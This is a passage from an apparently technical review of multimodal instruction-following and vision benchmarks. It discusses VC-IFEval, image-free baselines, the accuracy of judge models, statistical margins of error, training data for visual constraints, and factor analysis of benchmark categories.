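| Model B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

Model A is better at meeting constraints, while Model B's responses change more often when it has the image, so a developer would want to improve different things in each. The average also doesn't show how often a response both meets the constraints and changes when the model has the image. If CFA is a binary score, between 30% and 50% of Model A's responses do both, as do between 30% and 60% of Model B's.

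The results tables in He et al. give only the combined score. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 67.3%, the highest they report for an untrained model. Its CFA could be as low as 34.6%, if every response counted as influenced, or as high as 100%, if only 34.6% of responses did.

### Answering without the image

He and colleagues' main evidence that compliance alone is not enough is the photographer's journal entry from MM-IFEval, which a model wrote without seeing the photograph. None of the constraints gave a judge any reason to check the picture. (As printed in the paper, the entry lacks the sub-lists that one constraint required. It should therefore have failed that constraint, unless the paper's layout removed them.)

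To measure how common the problem is, researchers use an image-free baseline, which is a model's score on the whole benchmark without the images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports such baselines for six popular benchmarks. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, Gemini Pro scored 42.9% without images, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. Some questions in these benchmarks, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", gave away their own answers. Others, such as one about the capital of Nebraska, required only general knowledge.

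A third possible cause is leakage, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. The 2024 paper estimates it by comparing a vision-language model with the language model it contains, both without the images. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU, and its language model scored 25.7%. The paper attributes the 17.9-point difference to leakage during training on images and text. Some of the difference may instead arise because language models without this training sometimes refuse to answer questions about missing images. With the images, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8%, only 1.2 points more than without them.

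To build a benchmark without these problems, the researchers discarded every question that more than two of eight text-only models could answer. People then reviewed the remaining questions and selected 1,500 for the new benchmark, MMStar.

Later audits have found the same weakness in benchmarks that are still in use. Yuan and colleagues gave five recent models the questions without the images and collected eight answers to each question from each model. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, which is about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. Yuan and colleagues removed any question that the models answered correctly more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions. This eliminated 40.7% of all the questions.

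*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, examines 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini answered correctly without the image. In some, the text contained most of the necessary information. In others, the model could eliminate the wrong options or infer the answer from the form of the numbers. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* tests for clues like these in the options by hiding both the image and the question.

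Questions without answer options are much harder to guess. Singla and colleagues tested six small open models on existing questions that required a written answer. The models scored 40% to 69% with the images and 5% to 9% without them. VC-IFEval's constraints have no options either, but many of them allow a wide range of responses, so a judge could still pass many responses written without the image.

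He and colleagues could measure this easily, because they already collect a response without the image for every item. GPT-4o could mark those responses against the constraints too, which would give an image-free CFA for each type. If that score were only slightly below the ordinary CFA, models could satisfy the type without the image. This might well be true of the counterfactual type, since its night-time example depends so little on the picture.

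#### How to withhold an image

The wording of the prompt affects a model's score on an image-free baseline. Researchers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without mentioning it. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 did better in 23 of 30 subjects when the prompt did not mention the missing image, and worse in five. Baselines that ask for a guess may therefore underestimate how well a model can do without the image. VC-IFEval avoids this by using the same text with and without the image.

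Asadi and colleagues also found that four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when they had no images. Some of this was luck, since guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. As a remedy, they propose B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed about 75% of MMMU-Pro.

That is too strict for multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess counts as proof that a question is faulty. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), even if the text contained no clues. The remaining questions can also be oddly hard. On MicroVQA, which is about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the removal, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Asadi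 and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures. Yuan and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to luck because it averages 40 answers per question.

#### What a model could learn from the text

An image-free baseline measures what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn to answer from patterns in similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a stricter check. They divide a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested every part.

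On the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, the indoor video benchmark, this training raised the text-only model's score from 25.5% to 39.1%. On MMStar, the score rose only from 24.2% to 29.5%. Judging by the scores before this training, the two benchmarks seem about equally hard to answer without visual input, but VSI-Bench has far more patterns that a text-only model can learn to exploit.

Some of these patterns undermine a particular category. CV-Bench, another vision benchmark, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42. A model that had learned this could score well on depth without judging any distances.

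Training on similar questions can teach a model such patterns even when the test hasn't leaked. Brown and colleagues trained a small video model on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the apparent gain in spatial ability didn't require the videos. Researchers who train a model on a benchmark's question types should rerun the image-free baseline afterwards.

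### How reliable is the judge?

He et al. compared VC-IFEval's scoring with human judgement on 400 samples. People agreed with 90% of GPT-4o's direct verdicts on whether a response met its constraints, and with 92% of its comparative verdicts on whether the image influenced the response. A second judge, Qwen2.5-VL, agreed with 86% of the direct verdicts. These agreement rates don't measure the most important kind of error.

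For the direct verdicts, He and colleagues used only negative samples, and people checked whether the constraints that GPT-4o had marked as violated really were. The 90% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-4o passes a constraint that it should have failed. If GPT-4o passes 700 of 1,000 constraints and fails 300, and 90% of the failures are correct, the true compliance rate still depends heavily on the 700 passes that nobody checked.

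| Share of passes that are wrong | Constraints actually satisfied | True compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 + 30 | 73% |
| 10% | 630 + 30 | 66% |
| 30% | 490 + 30 | 52% |

The samples also came from the training data, not from the 300 benchmark items. Most negative responses in that data come from prompts with half the constraints removed, so they tend to leave out a requested topic altogether. That is much easier to spot than an error such as the wrong number of chairs.

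The other two figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each verdict occurred. If two judges each passed 70% of the constraints at random, they would agree 58% of the time. If GPT-4o and the human reviewers both answered "Influenced" for 95% of the pairs, chance alone would produce about 90% agreement. Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents cases in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from the same family as the second judge, gave high scores to fluent responses with miscounted objects or wrong colours.

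#### Errors that judges let through

Other research suggests that wrong passes are common. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had judge models choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it, so it hardly used the image.

The judges tended to choose whichever answer contained more information. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower when the more informative answer was wrong. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. The correct answer was that the name isn't visible, and the other was an invented name, supposedly written on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model gave the correct answer when asked the question directly. Longer answers are usually more informative,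 but length explained only part of the gap, which was still about 45 points for GPT-4o when Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long.

VC-IFEval's direct marking may be less vulnerable, because GPT-4o judges each constraint separately and isn't told to reward detail. The validation by He and colleagues can't confirm this, because it excludes the passes.

Newer judges have similar problems. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in good responses, such as changing a dalmatian to a labrador or moving a book from under a table to on top of it, and did the same with generated images. They then tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Qwen model as judges. In some cases the judges missed more than half of the errors, and they had particular trouble with spatial relations and fine details of composition. Sometimes a judge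 mentioned the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score.

The judges did best when they could compare the faulty version with the original, and worst when they marked one response by itself. VC-IFEval's direct marking also scores each response by itself, because it has no correct response to compare with. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 judge models and likewise found that many neglect important evidence in the image or the text.

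GPT-4o is itself weak at counting, perspective and locating text, so the passes it gives wrongly are unlikely to be spread evenly across the ten types. He and colleagues could test this by having people check a random sample of passes for each type.

### How precise would a score for one type be?

He and colleagues publish no scores by constraint type. If they did, each score would have a fairly wide margin of error. Suppose, for example, that all 300 items have six constraints each, spread evenly over the ten types, and that a model satisfies 67% of them.

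1. There are 300 × 6 = 1,800 verdicts, or 180 for each type.
2. The standard error for one type is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 180), or about 3.5 percentage points.
3. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 7 points.

A score of 67% for counting would therefore be compatible with a true rate from 60% to 74%. If two such scores are independent, the margin of error on their difference is about 10 points, so a model that scores 67% on counting and 60% on spatial constraints may be equally good at both.

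The types are unlikely to be evenly spread, because a model chose the six for each image. If it seldom chose a type, the margin for that type would be much wider.

| Verdicts for the type | 95% margin at 67% |
|---|---|
| 300 (one for every image) | 5 points |
| 180 (even spread) | 7 points |
| 60 | 12 points |
| 30 | 17 points |

The calculation also assumes that the verdicts are independent. Verdicts on the same image may be correlated, since a model that misreads a cluttered scene can fail several constraints at once. This affects the score for one type if some images have two constraints of that type. For example, if the 180 verdicts came in pairs from 90 images, with a correlation of 0.5 within each pair, the margin would grow from 7 to more than 8 points. The effect on the overall score could be larger, since its margin would be about 2 points with 1,800 independent verdicts but about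 5 if all six verdicts on each image agreed.

More items would narrow these margins but would not correct a judge's mistakes. If GPT-4o regularly marks wrong counts as correct, a larger benchmark would only estimate the inflated score more precisely.

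## What are the categories used for besides ranking models?

### Training on visual constraints

VC-IFEngine, the pipeline used to build VC-IFEval, can generate training data as well as test items. He et al. used it to generate instructions for about 10,000 images, then used Qwen2.5-VL-32B to generate the responses. The resulting dataset, VC-IFInstruct, is for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

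A second set, VC-IFDPO, has 10,000 preference pairs. The better response in each pair comes from VC-IFInstruct. For 80% of the pairs, He and colleagues generated the worse response from a prompt with half of its constraints randomly removed. If the full prompt for the café photograph asks for the number of blue chairs and the shortened one doesn't, the worse response will probably leave the number out. For the other 20%, they kept the prompt but altered important parts of the image with an image generator. If the edit turns the chairs green, the worse response will describe green chairs that aren't in the original photograph. A training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one.

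Two annotators checked 200 items from each set and found that 84% of the example responses met at least 83% of their constraints. Both annotators preferred the supposedly better response in 80% of the pairs. A model may learn nothing from the remaining pairs, or learn the wrong thing.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VC-IFEval | MM-IFEval | IFEval (text only) | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 57.3 | 54.3 | 69.4 | 83.2 |
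| After VC-IFInstruct | 63.0 | 55.0 | 69.6 | 82.1 |
| After VC-IFDPO | 66.1 | 55.8 | 70.1 | 82.8 |
| After MM-IFEngine's example responses | 60.1 | – | – | – |
| After MM-IFEngine's preference pairs | 61.2 | – | – | – |

The largest gains are on VC-IFEval, whose items come from the same pipeline as the training data. VC-IFDPO contains thousands of instructions in the same style as the test, with the same ten types of constraint. MM-IFEngine's data does not come from that pipeline, so the comparison between the two is not quite fair. On the two instruction-following tests from other sources, VC-IFDPO added only 1.5 and 0.7 points.

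He and colleagues also conclude that their data improves general visual reasoning, but the effect appears small. On MMBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell slightly and LLaVA-NeXT's rose by about one point.

#### What the preference pairs teach

He and colleagues compared several ways of making the worse responses.

| How they made the worse responses | Score on VC-IFEval |
|---|---|
| Removed a third of the constraints | 64.4 |
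| Removed two thirds | 67.3 |
| Removed all of them | 68.8 |
| Withheld the image | 59.3 |
| Edited the image in half of the pairs and withheld it in the rest | 60.6 |

The model improved more when more constraints were removed. One likely reason is that the pairs became more reliable. A response written with a third of the constraints missing may still satisfy the missing ones by accident, but this is less likely when all of them are missing.

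Pairs that differ in visual input helped much less than pairs that differ in the prompt's constraints. This suggests that the model mainly learned to cover every topic in a long instruction, and only secondarily to examine images more carefully. When the worse responses came from prompts with all constraints removed, the 7B model scored 68.8, higher than the 67.3 of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which wrote the better responses.

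The published examples fit this explanation. In the ski-resort pair, the prompt gives away the comparison of crowds and both responses repeat it, so the pair doesn't teach a model to make that comparison itself. The responses differ mainly in whether they predict what would happen if the lift stopped. In the conference-room example from VC-IFInstruct, the instruction is to count the chairs, and the model response gives "at least 16". A model trained to imitate that response will learn to mention a number but may not learn to count.

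### Rewards that a program can check

Xiao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on 13,547 prompts with an average of three constraints each. The model writes its own responses, and the reward for each response is the share of constraints it meets. A program checks every constraint.

The model writes four responses to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For example, a prompt might have three constraints, and the responses might meet three, two, two and one of them.

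1. The rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33.
2. Their average is 0.67.
3. Training makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely. The middle two have no effect.

If all four responses met the same number of constraints, the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MM-IFEval-Pro rose from 78.7% to 89.3%, and InternVL3.5-8B's rose from 64.6% to 87.6%. As with VC-IFEval, the test and training items come from the same pipeline. MM-IFEval is a better test of which gains transfer, because it has separate scores for its two kinds of item.

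| MM-IFEval score (%) | Output constraints, before | Output constraints, after | Questions tied to the image, before | Questions tied to the image, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 65.0 | 51 | 52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 51.6 | 55.9 | 34 | 33 |

Qwen and InternVL both got better at output constraints, but on the 100 questions tied to the image, each model's score changed by the equivalent of only one question. Their averages over nine general benchmarks also barely changed, from 66.8 to 67.2 for Qwen and from 63.7 to 63.4 for InternVL.

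This is to be expected, since most of the 52 types of constraint in the training data concern length, keywords, numbers or layout. Xiao and colleagues include a few visual constraints with recorded answers, such as drawing a box around a named object. The same method would work for counting the chairs in a photograph if the correct number is recorded, but not for describing a mood.

### Training for consistent answers

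A model can also learn from the relation between two of its own answers. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConVBench, a benchmark of 686 images, each with two related questions. Its six categories are action and state, complex counting (with reflections or partly hidden objects), spatial reasoning, cause and intent, common sense, and time. In one example, a model answers first that a batter has already hit the ball, and then that the ball is flying towards the batter.

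The benchmark reports how often a model gets both questions right and how often its answers are consistent, meaning both right or both wrong. Consistency alone is a weak measure. For example, DeepSeek-VL2-tiny was consistent on 62% of the pairs but got both questions right on only 4%.

Jing and colleagues call the paired questions logically equivalent, but some are only closely related. A missed ball also moves away once it has passed the batter, so the answer "away" doesn't prove that the batter hit it.

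For training, GPT-4.1 wrote question pairs and answers for 5,000 photographs. Each answer from the model being trained earns 1 point if it matches GPT-4.1's and another 0.5 if the model's two answers are consistent. The consistency reward is useful because GPT-4.1 often got both answers wrong. If the right answers are "yes" and "away" but GPT-4.1 recorded "no" and "towards", a model that answers correctly matches neither but still gets the 0.5 for consistency.

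| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ConVBench, both right | ConVBench, consistent | V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.2% | 41.9% | 64.4% |
| After imitating answers | 67.0% | 72.6% | 57.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.4% | 69.3% | 80.2% |
| After both | 67.9% | 73.8% | 76.0% |

A score on a benchmark's own categories isn't enough to judge a training method. Training by imitation raised the ConVBench score slightly more than reinforcement learning did, but it lowered the score on V\*Bench, a separate test of finding small details in photographs. Reinforcement learning improved both scores.

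The gains on ConVBench may partly come from learning how to answer such questions. Each question has two options, so random guessing would give consistent answers half the time, but the untrained model did worse. It may have favoured certain answers or written its answers in a form the marking program rejected.

The improvement also varied by category. After reinforcement learning, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 32% to 62% for spatial reasoning and from 38% to 55% for complex counting, the smallest gain of the six categories.

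### Rules set by deployers

Yeo and Kim use categories to make sure that their benchmark, VSysBench, tests a wide range of the rules that companies set for a model. A company that builds a product on a vision-language model usually puts these standing rules in a system message, which comes before anything the user writes. A shopping assistant, for example, might have to state where each product is in the picture.

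| Group | Types | Example of a rule | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | Explain the picture to a young child | 474 |
| Format | 6 | Use no more than three sentences | 496 |
| Background knowledge | 3 | Describe a building by its appearance, without naming it | 392 |
| Content control | 5 | Count the boxes and add a label if there are three or more | 454 |
| Visual processing | 3 | Give the position of every object mentioned | 442 |

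The group names don't fully separate visual constraints from the rest. Three of the content-control types depend on what is in the picture, as in the example about boxes, and they account for 260 of that group's 454 items.

#### Selecting a balanced set

VSysBench starts with 517 questions about images from MM-Vet v2. GPT-5.1 wrote one rule of each of the 22 types for every question, producing 11,374 candidates, of which 10,208 remained after filtering for correct answers and checkable rules.

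GPT-5.1 then ranked the candidates on how realistic each rule was and how clearly a judge could tell whether a response followed it. Yeo and Kim converted the ranks to scores from 1 to 5 and combined them:

Q = 10 × (lower score) + (sum of both scores)

The formula favours rules without a serious weakness. A rule with two scores of 3 gets 36, while a rule with a 5 and a 2 gets only 27. An optimisation program chose the set of rules with the highest total score, taking at most one rule per group for each image. This gave 2,545 items, with 507 to 512 in each group. A person then reviewed the 589 borderline items and removed 287, leaving 2,258.

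The final groups are still similar in size, so each has enough items for a meaningful score. VC-IFEngine has no such step.

#### The joint satisfaction rate

A judge model, GPT-5-Mini, gives each response one score for following the rule and another for answering the question, both from 0 to 1. A response complies if its first score is at least 0.8. The joint satisfaction rate (JSR) is the average answer score, with every response that breaks the rule counted as zero:

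JSR = (1/N) Σ 1[cᵢ ≥ 0.8] · pᵢ

Here c is the compliance score, p is the answer score, and the bracket equals 1 if the response complies and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the rule is to give every object's position in square brackets, and the user asks what colours the café chairs are. The correct answer is blue and red.

| Invented response | Compliance score | Answer score | Counts towards JSR |
|---|---|---|---|
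| "The chairs [left] are blue and red." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The chairs are blue and red." | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "The chairs [left] are green." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "The chairs [left] are blue." | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

1. Compliance: three of the four responses follow the rule, so the rate is 75%.
2. Task accuracy: (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 62.5%.
3. JSR: (1 + 0 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 37.5%.

This model looks fairly good on the first two figures, but it seldom does both things at once. With JSR, unlike VC-IFEval's combined score, a high result on one part can't make up for a low result on the other.

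#### The cost of added rules

Every model answered less accurately when it had to follow a rule. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.1% on the original questions but 52.4% when given rules that did not conflict with the user's request. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.7% to 48.4%.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the judge. Opus's accuracy under the same rules was 70.8% when GPT-4o marked its answers and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Against the baseline of 83.1%, the loss could be 31, 12 or 7 points. Yeo and Kim published the other two judges' marks only for answers given under rules, so the baseline might also change with another judge. All three judges ranked the nine models they marked in the same order, which makes the comparison between models more trustworthy than the size of the loss.

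#### Scores by group

Yeo and Kim write in their abstract that visual constraints are the hardest category for every model, but this is not true of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the user's request is compatible with the rule.

| JSR (%) | Style | Format | Background knowledge | Content control | Visual processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 47.3 | 41.3 | 44.9 | 37.8 |
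| GPT-5.4 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.7 | 42.7 | 32.0 | 41.1 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 27.6 | 35.7 | 26.8 | 34.9 | 22.2 |

For those two models, visual processing is only one or two points ahead of background knowledge. With about 400 items in each group, chance could easily produce gaps of that size.

A table like this can help a company choose a model. Opus has the highest overall JSR, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better on visual processing, which might matter more for the shopping assistant. The difference is again only about two points, so the company should test both models on its own rules before deciding.

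When users ask for something that conflicts with the rules, compliance usually falls, much further for some models than for others.

### Which categories laboratories report

Developers can use category scores to decide what to work on next, and their public reports give some idea of which categories they track. Four reports from 2026 categorize their image tests quite differently from one another.

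| Report | Documents or text | Counting | Spatial | Mood, role-play, counterfactual or abstract meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keye-VL-2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ZAYA1-VL-8B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

"Yes" means the report has a separate heading or benchmark for the category. "No" doesn't rule out related questions in a broader test.

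Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has the least detail. Its main table of vision results covers five benchmarks: university-level questions, mathematics, medicine, infographics and document parsing. A developer can't learn from these scores whether Gemma 4 can count chairs or tell left from right. The report covers instruction following only for text, so the largest model's score of 98.9% on IFEval is not evidence that it can follow a visual constraint.

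The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to VC-IFEval's objective group. It has separate benchmarks for reading text, locating objects, counting, spatial relations and hallucination (describing things that aren't there).

Similar headings can cover different tests. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists counting under its own heading in the results table, but its text describes the two counting benchmarks as measures of "spatial and object-level understanding". A model could do well on both benchmarks without being able to identify which of two chairs is nearer.

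A model's scores can vary widely within one category, even a clearly named one. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) groups benchmarks by capability and lists competitors' scores beside Seed2.0's. Seed2.0 Pro scores 90.5% on one benchmark in the visual mathematics group and 61.9% on another.

Laboratories also tend to emphasise the categories they have worked on. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) reports 11 spatial benchmarks and describes spatial reasoning as the ability that one stage of training most directly targeted. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* highlights visual reasoning, perception, spatial reasoning and long inputs. Such scores can show whether targeted training worked, but the missing categories matter just as much to a reader looking for a model's weaknesses.

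## Do the categories measure separate abilities?

One constraint in He and colleagues' sample set for a street scene requires the model to compare the density of the crowd in the foreground and the background. This constraint is a comparison, but it is also spatial, because the model must separate the foreground from the background, and numerical, because density is the number of people in a given area. A constraint that combines two or more categories is a composite constraint.

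Suppose the foreground has 12 people on 20 square metres of pavement and the background has 30 people on 100 square metres. The foreground is denser, with 0.6 people per square metre compared with 0.3. If a model answers that the background is denser, its answer alone doesn't show which step went wrong, but follow-up questions might help.

| Follow-up question | Correct answer | A wrong answer suggests trouble with |
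|---|---|---|
| Which people are in the foreground? | The 12 nearest the camera | Position |
| How many people are in each part? | 12 and 30 | Counting |
| How large is each area? | About 20 and 100 square metres | Distance and size |
| Which is denser, 12 people on 20 square metres or 30 on 100? | 12 on 20 | Comparison, or the meaning of density |

The last question needs no image, so it tests the comparison by itself. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four right 66% of the time (0.9⁴). So it could do badly on composite constraints without being especially weak in any one category. A correct answer is also weak evidence, because a model guessing between foreground and background will be right half the time.

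Composite constraints also tend to make category scores correlate across models. If a benchmark labels the crowd constraint only as comparative, a model that is bad at counting will lose points for comparison as well. VC-IFEngine's final check tests for excessive overlap between the constraints for an image, but not for a single constraint that covers several types.

### Redundancy

Researchers can look for this pattern in published scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, assume that two categories that test similar abilities will rank models in a similar order. They measure the similarity mainly with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

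ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on counting and B, A, C, D, E on comparison. A and B each differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

A category's redundancy is its average correlation with the other categories. A benchmark's redundancy is the average redundancy of its categories. Suppose that, across a larger group of models, counting and comparison correlate at 0.9, counting and mood at 0.5, and comparison and mood at 0.4.

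1. Counting: (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70
2. Comparison: (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65
3. Mood: (0.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.45
4. Whole benchmark: (0.70 + 0.65 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.60

Redundancy is an average, so it can hide near-duplicates. The models rank almost identically on counting and comparison, but neither category has a redundancy above 0.7, and adding more unrelated categories would lower both figures. The correlation between two categories is a better basis for deciding whether to merge them.

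Zhang and colleagues applied the method to MMBench, analyzing the 50 strongest and 50 weakest models separately. The strongest models ranked in nearly the same order on image emotion and social relation, perhaps because both often depend on people's faces and posture. Structured image-text understanding, which covers material such as charts and tables, overlapped with text reading and spatial relationships, as one would expect of a category that combines several skills. The rankings for celebrity recognition were unlike those for the other categories. Celebrity recognition depends on knowing who people are, while most of the others depend on perception.

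Among the weakest models, scores on nearly all the categories were more closely correlated, with most pairs above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak models tend to improve at everything together, while strong models have mastered the basics and differ on harder tasks. Whether two categories are redundant therefore depends partly on which models are tested. Two categories that look interchangeable in a test of weak models might still reveal a useful difference between two leading ones.

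### Factor analysis

Redundancy compares categories two at a time. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden scores, called factors, that could explain all the correlations at once. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the test's scores follow that factor. Some of the variation in a test's scores is unique to that test, and may be noise or an ability that no other test measures.

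With a single factor, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for counting, 0.8 for comparison and 0.5 for mood.

| Pair | Predicted correlation | Correlation in the example above |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and comparison | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Counting and mood | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Comparison and mood | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.4 |

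The factor accounts for most of the correlation with mood, but counting and comparison correlate more strongly with each other than it predicts. They may share something else, which a second factor could represent. A real analysis needs many more than three tests. Researchers name each factor based on which tests have high loadings on it, so the name is an interpretation.

Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, made an early attempt to apply this method to models that read images. They took four models from 2023 and trained a separate version of each model on each of 23 tasks. They then tested these versions and the four originals on 29 tasks, which gave 4 × 24 × 29 = 2,784 scores. Their data therefore show how training on one task affects performance on others, as well as how the models compare.

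Tiong and colleagues found one dominant factor and thought it probably reflected general ability with images and text. After removing its influence, they found six more factors.

| Factor | Main pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | Groups three captioning tests |
| 2 and 3 | Separate questions with free-form answers from multiple-choice ones |
| 4 and 5 | Separate reading text and numbers from reasoning or outside knowledge |
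| 6 | Groups tests of spatial relations, including CLEVR |

Factors 2 and 3 mostly reflect the form of the answer. Answer length also had a strong effect. The scale for measuring this sets 0 as no change from the original model and 1 as matching the best training task. Models trained to give answers of one to three words averaged −0.03 on other tests with answers of that length and −0.85 on tests that required more than 40 words.

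Format can also hide a shared ability. Two of the tests used cartoons from *The New Yorker*. In one, the model had to pick the funniest caption, and in the other, it had to explain the joke. Tiong and colleagues found no humour factor linking the two, which they attribute to the difference in answer format and length.

The researchers then analysed the free-form and multiple-choice questions separately and found much the same three groups in each: outside knowledge, text reading, and general or spatial questions. This makes the groups more convincing, because the contrast between the two formats can't have produced them. The six factors were less stable. Factors derived from three models fitted the fourth fairly well when it was MiniGPT-4 or mPLUG-Owl, but badly when it was BLIP-2 or LLaVA.

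Studies of text-only models also disagree on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The number of factors depends on which models and tests researchers include, so they can't use it to determine how many abilities a model has.

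### Removing general ability

A model with more training and a better language component will probably do better in most categories, even if the categories measure different abilities. To find out how much of the overlap between benchmarks this explains, *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks related to robots and physical spaces. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.49.

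They estimated each model's general ability from nine other benchmarks, including tests of college-level knowledge, document reading and video. After they removed the influence of general ability, the average strength of the correlations fell to 0.25, and the number of pairs that correlated above 0.5 fell from 34 to six.

| Pair of benchmarks | What they test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | Spatial relations; depth and counting | 0.88 | 0.78 |
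| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | Pointing to free space; pointing to a described place | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ERQA and MindCube | Planning for robots; combining several views | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | Planning for robots; spatial relations | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | Indoor video; varied perception tasks | 0.00 | −0.36 |

A raw correlation between two benchmarks can be misleading whether it is high or close to zero. Scores on ERQA and EmbSpatial were highly correlated until the researchers controlled for general ability. Scores on VSI-Bench and BLINK had a correlation close to zero, but among models of similar general ability, those that did better on one tended to do worse on the other.

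Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that the benchmarks in each of the two closest pairs measure the same specific ability. The case is stronger for EmbSpatial and CV-Bench than for Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench are both multiple-choice, but so are eight of the other benchmarks, so the format alone can't explain why these two are so close. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench are the only two that require coordinates. Some models may do badly on both because they write coordinates in an unexpected form, even if they can find the right place.

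Near-duplicate benchmarks also affect rankings, because an average over all benchmarks counts their shared ability twice. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each of the two closest pairs into a single score, 22 of the 51 models moved at least three places. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places.

Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, found an even larger effect with 45 models and 13 document tasks. Controlling for overall model quality reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.66 to 0.09. Tasks that the researchers had grouped together remained correlated, so the groups capture something beyond overall quality. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern for categories taken from psychological tests.

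If researchers measure a model's general quality by its average on the same tasks, they lower the correlations that remain after accounting for general quality, because a model that is above its own average on one task must be below it on another. With 13 unrelated tasks, the remaining correlations would average about −0.08. Navasardyan and Davtyan avoided this problem by measuring general quality on separate benchmarks.

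### Other reasons for high correlations

Besides general ability, the choice of training data can make separate abilities look alike. Developers who collect a lot of counting data may also collect a lot of spatial data. Their models would then do well in both categories, even if training on one didn't help with the other. This is hard to rule out when many of the models are related. In Navasardyan and Davtyan's audit, 19 of the 51 models are Qwen models or build on one, and another 11 are InternVL models, so the audit has far fewer than 51 independent models.

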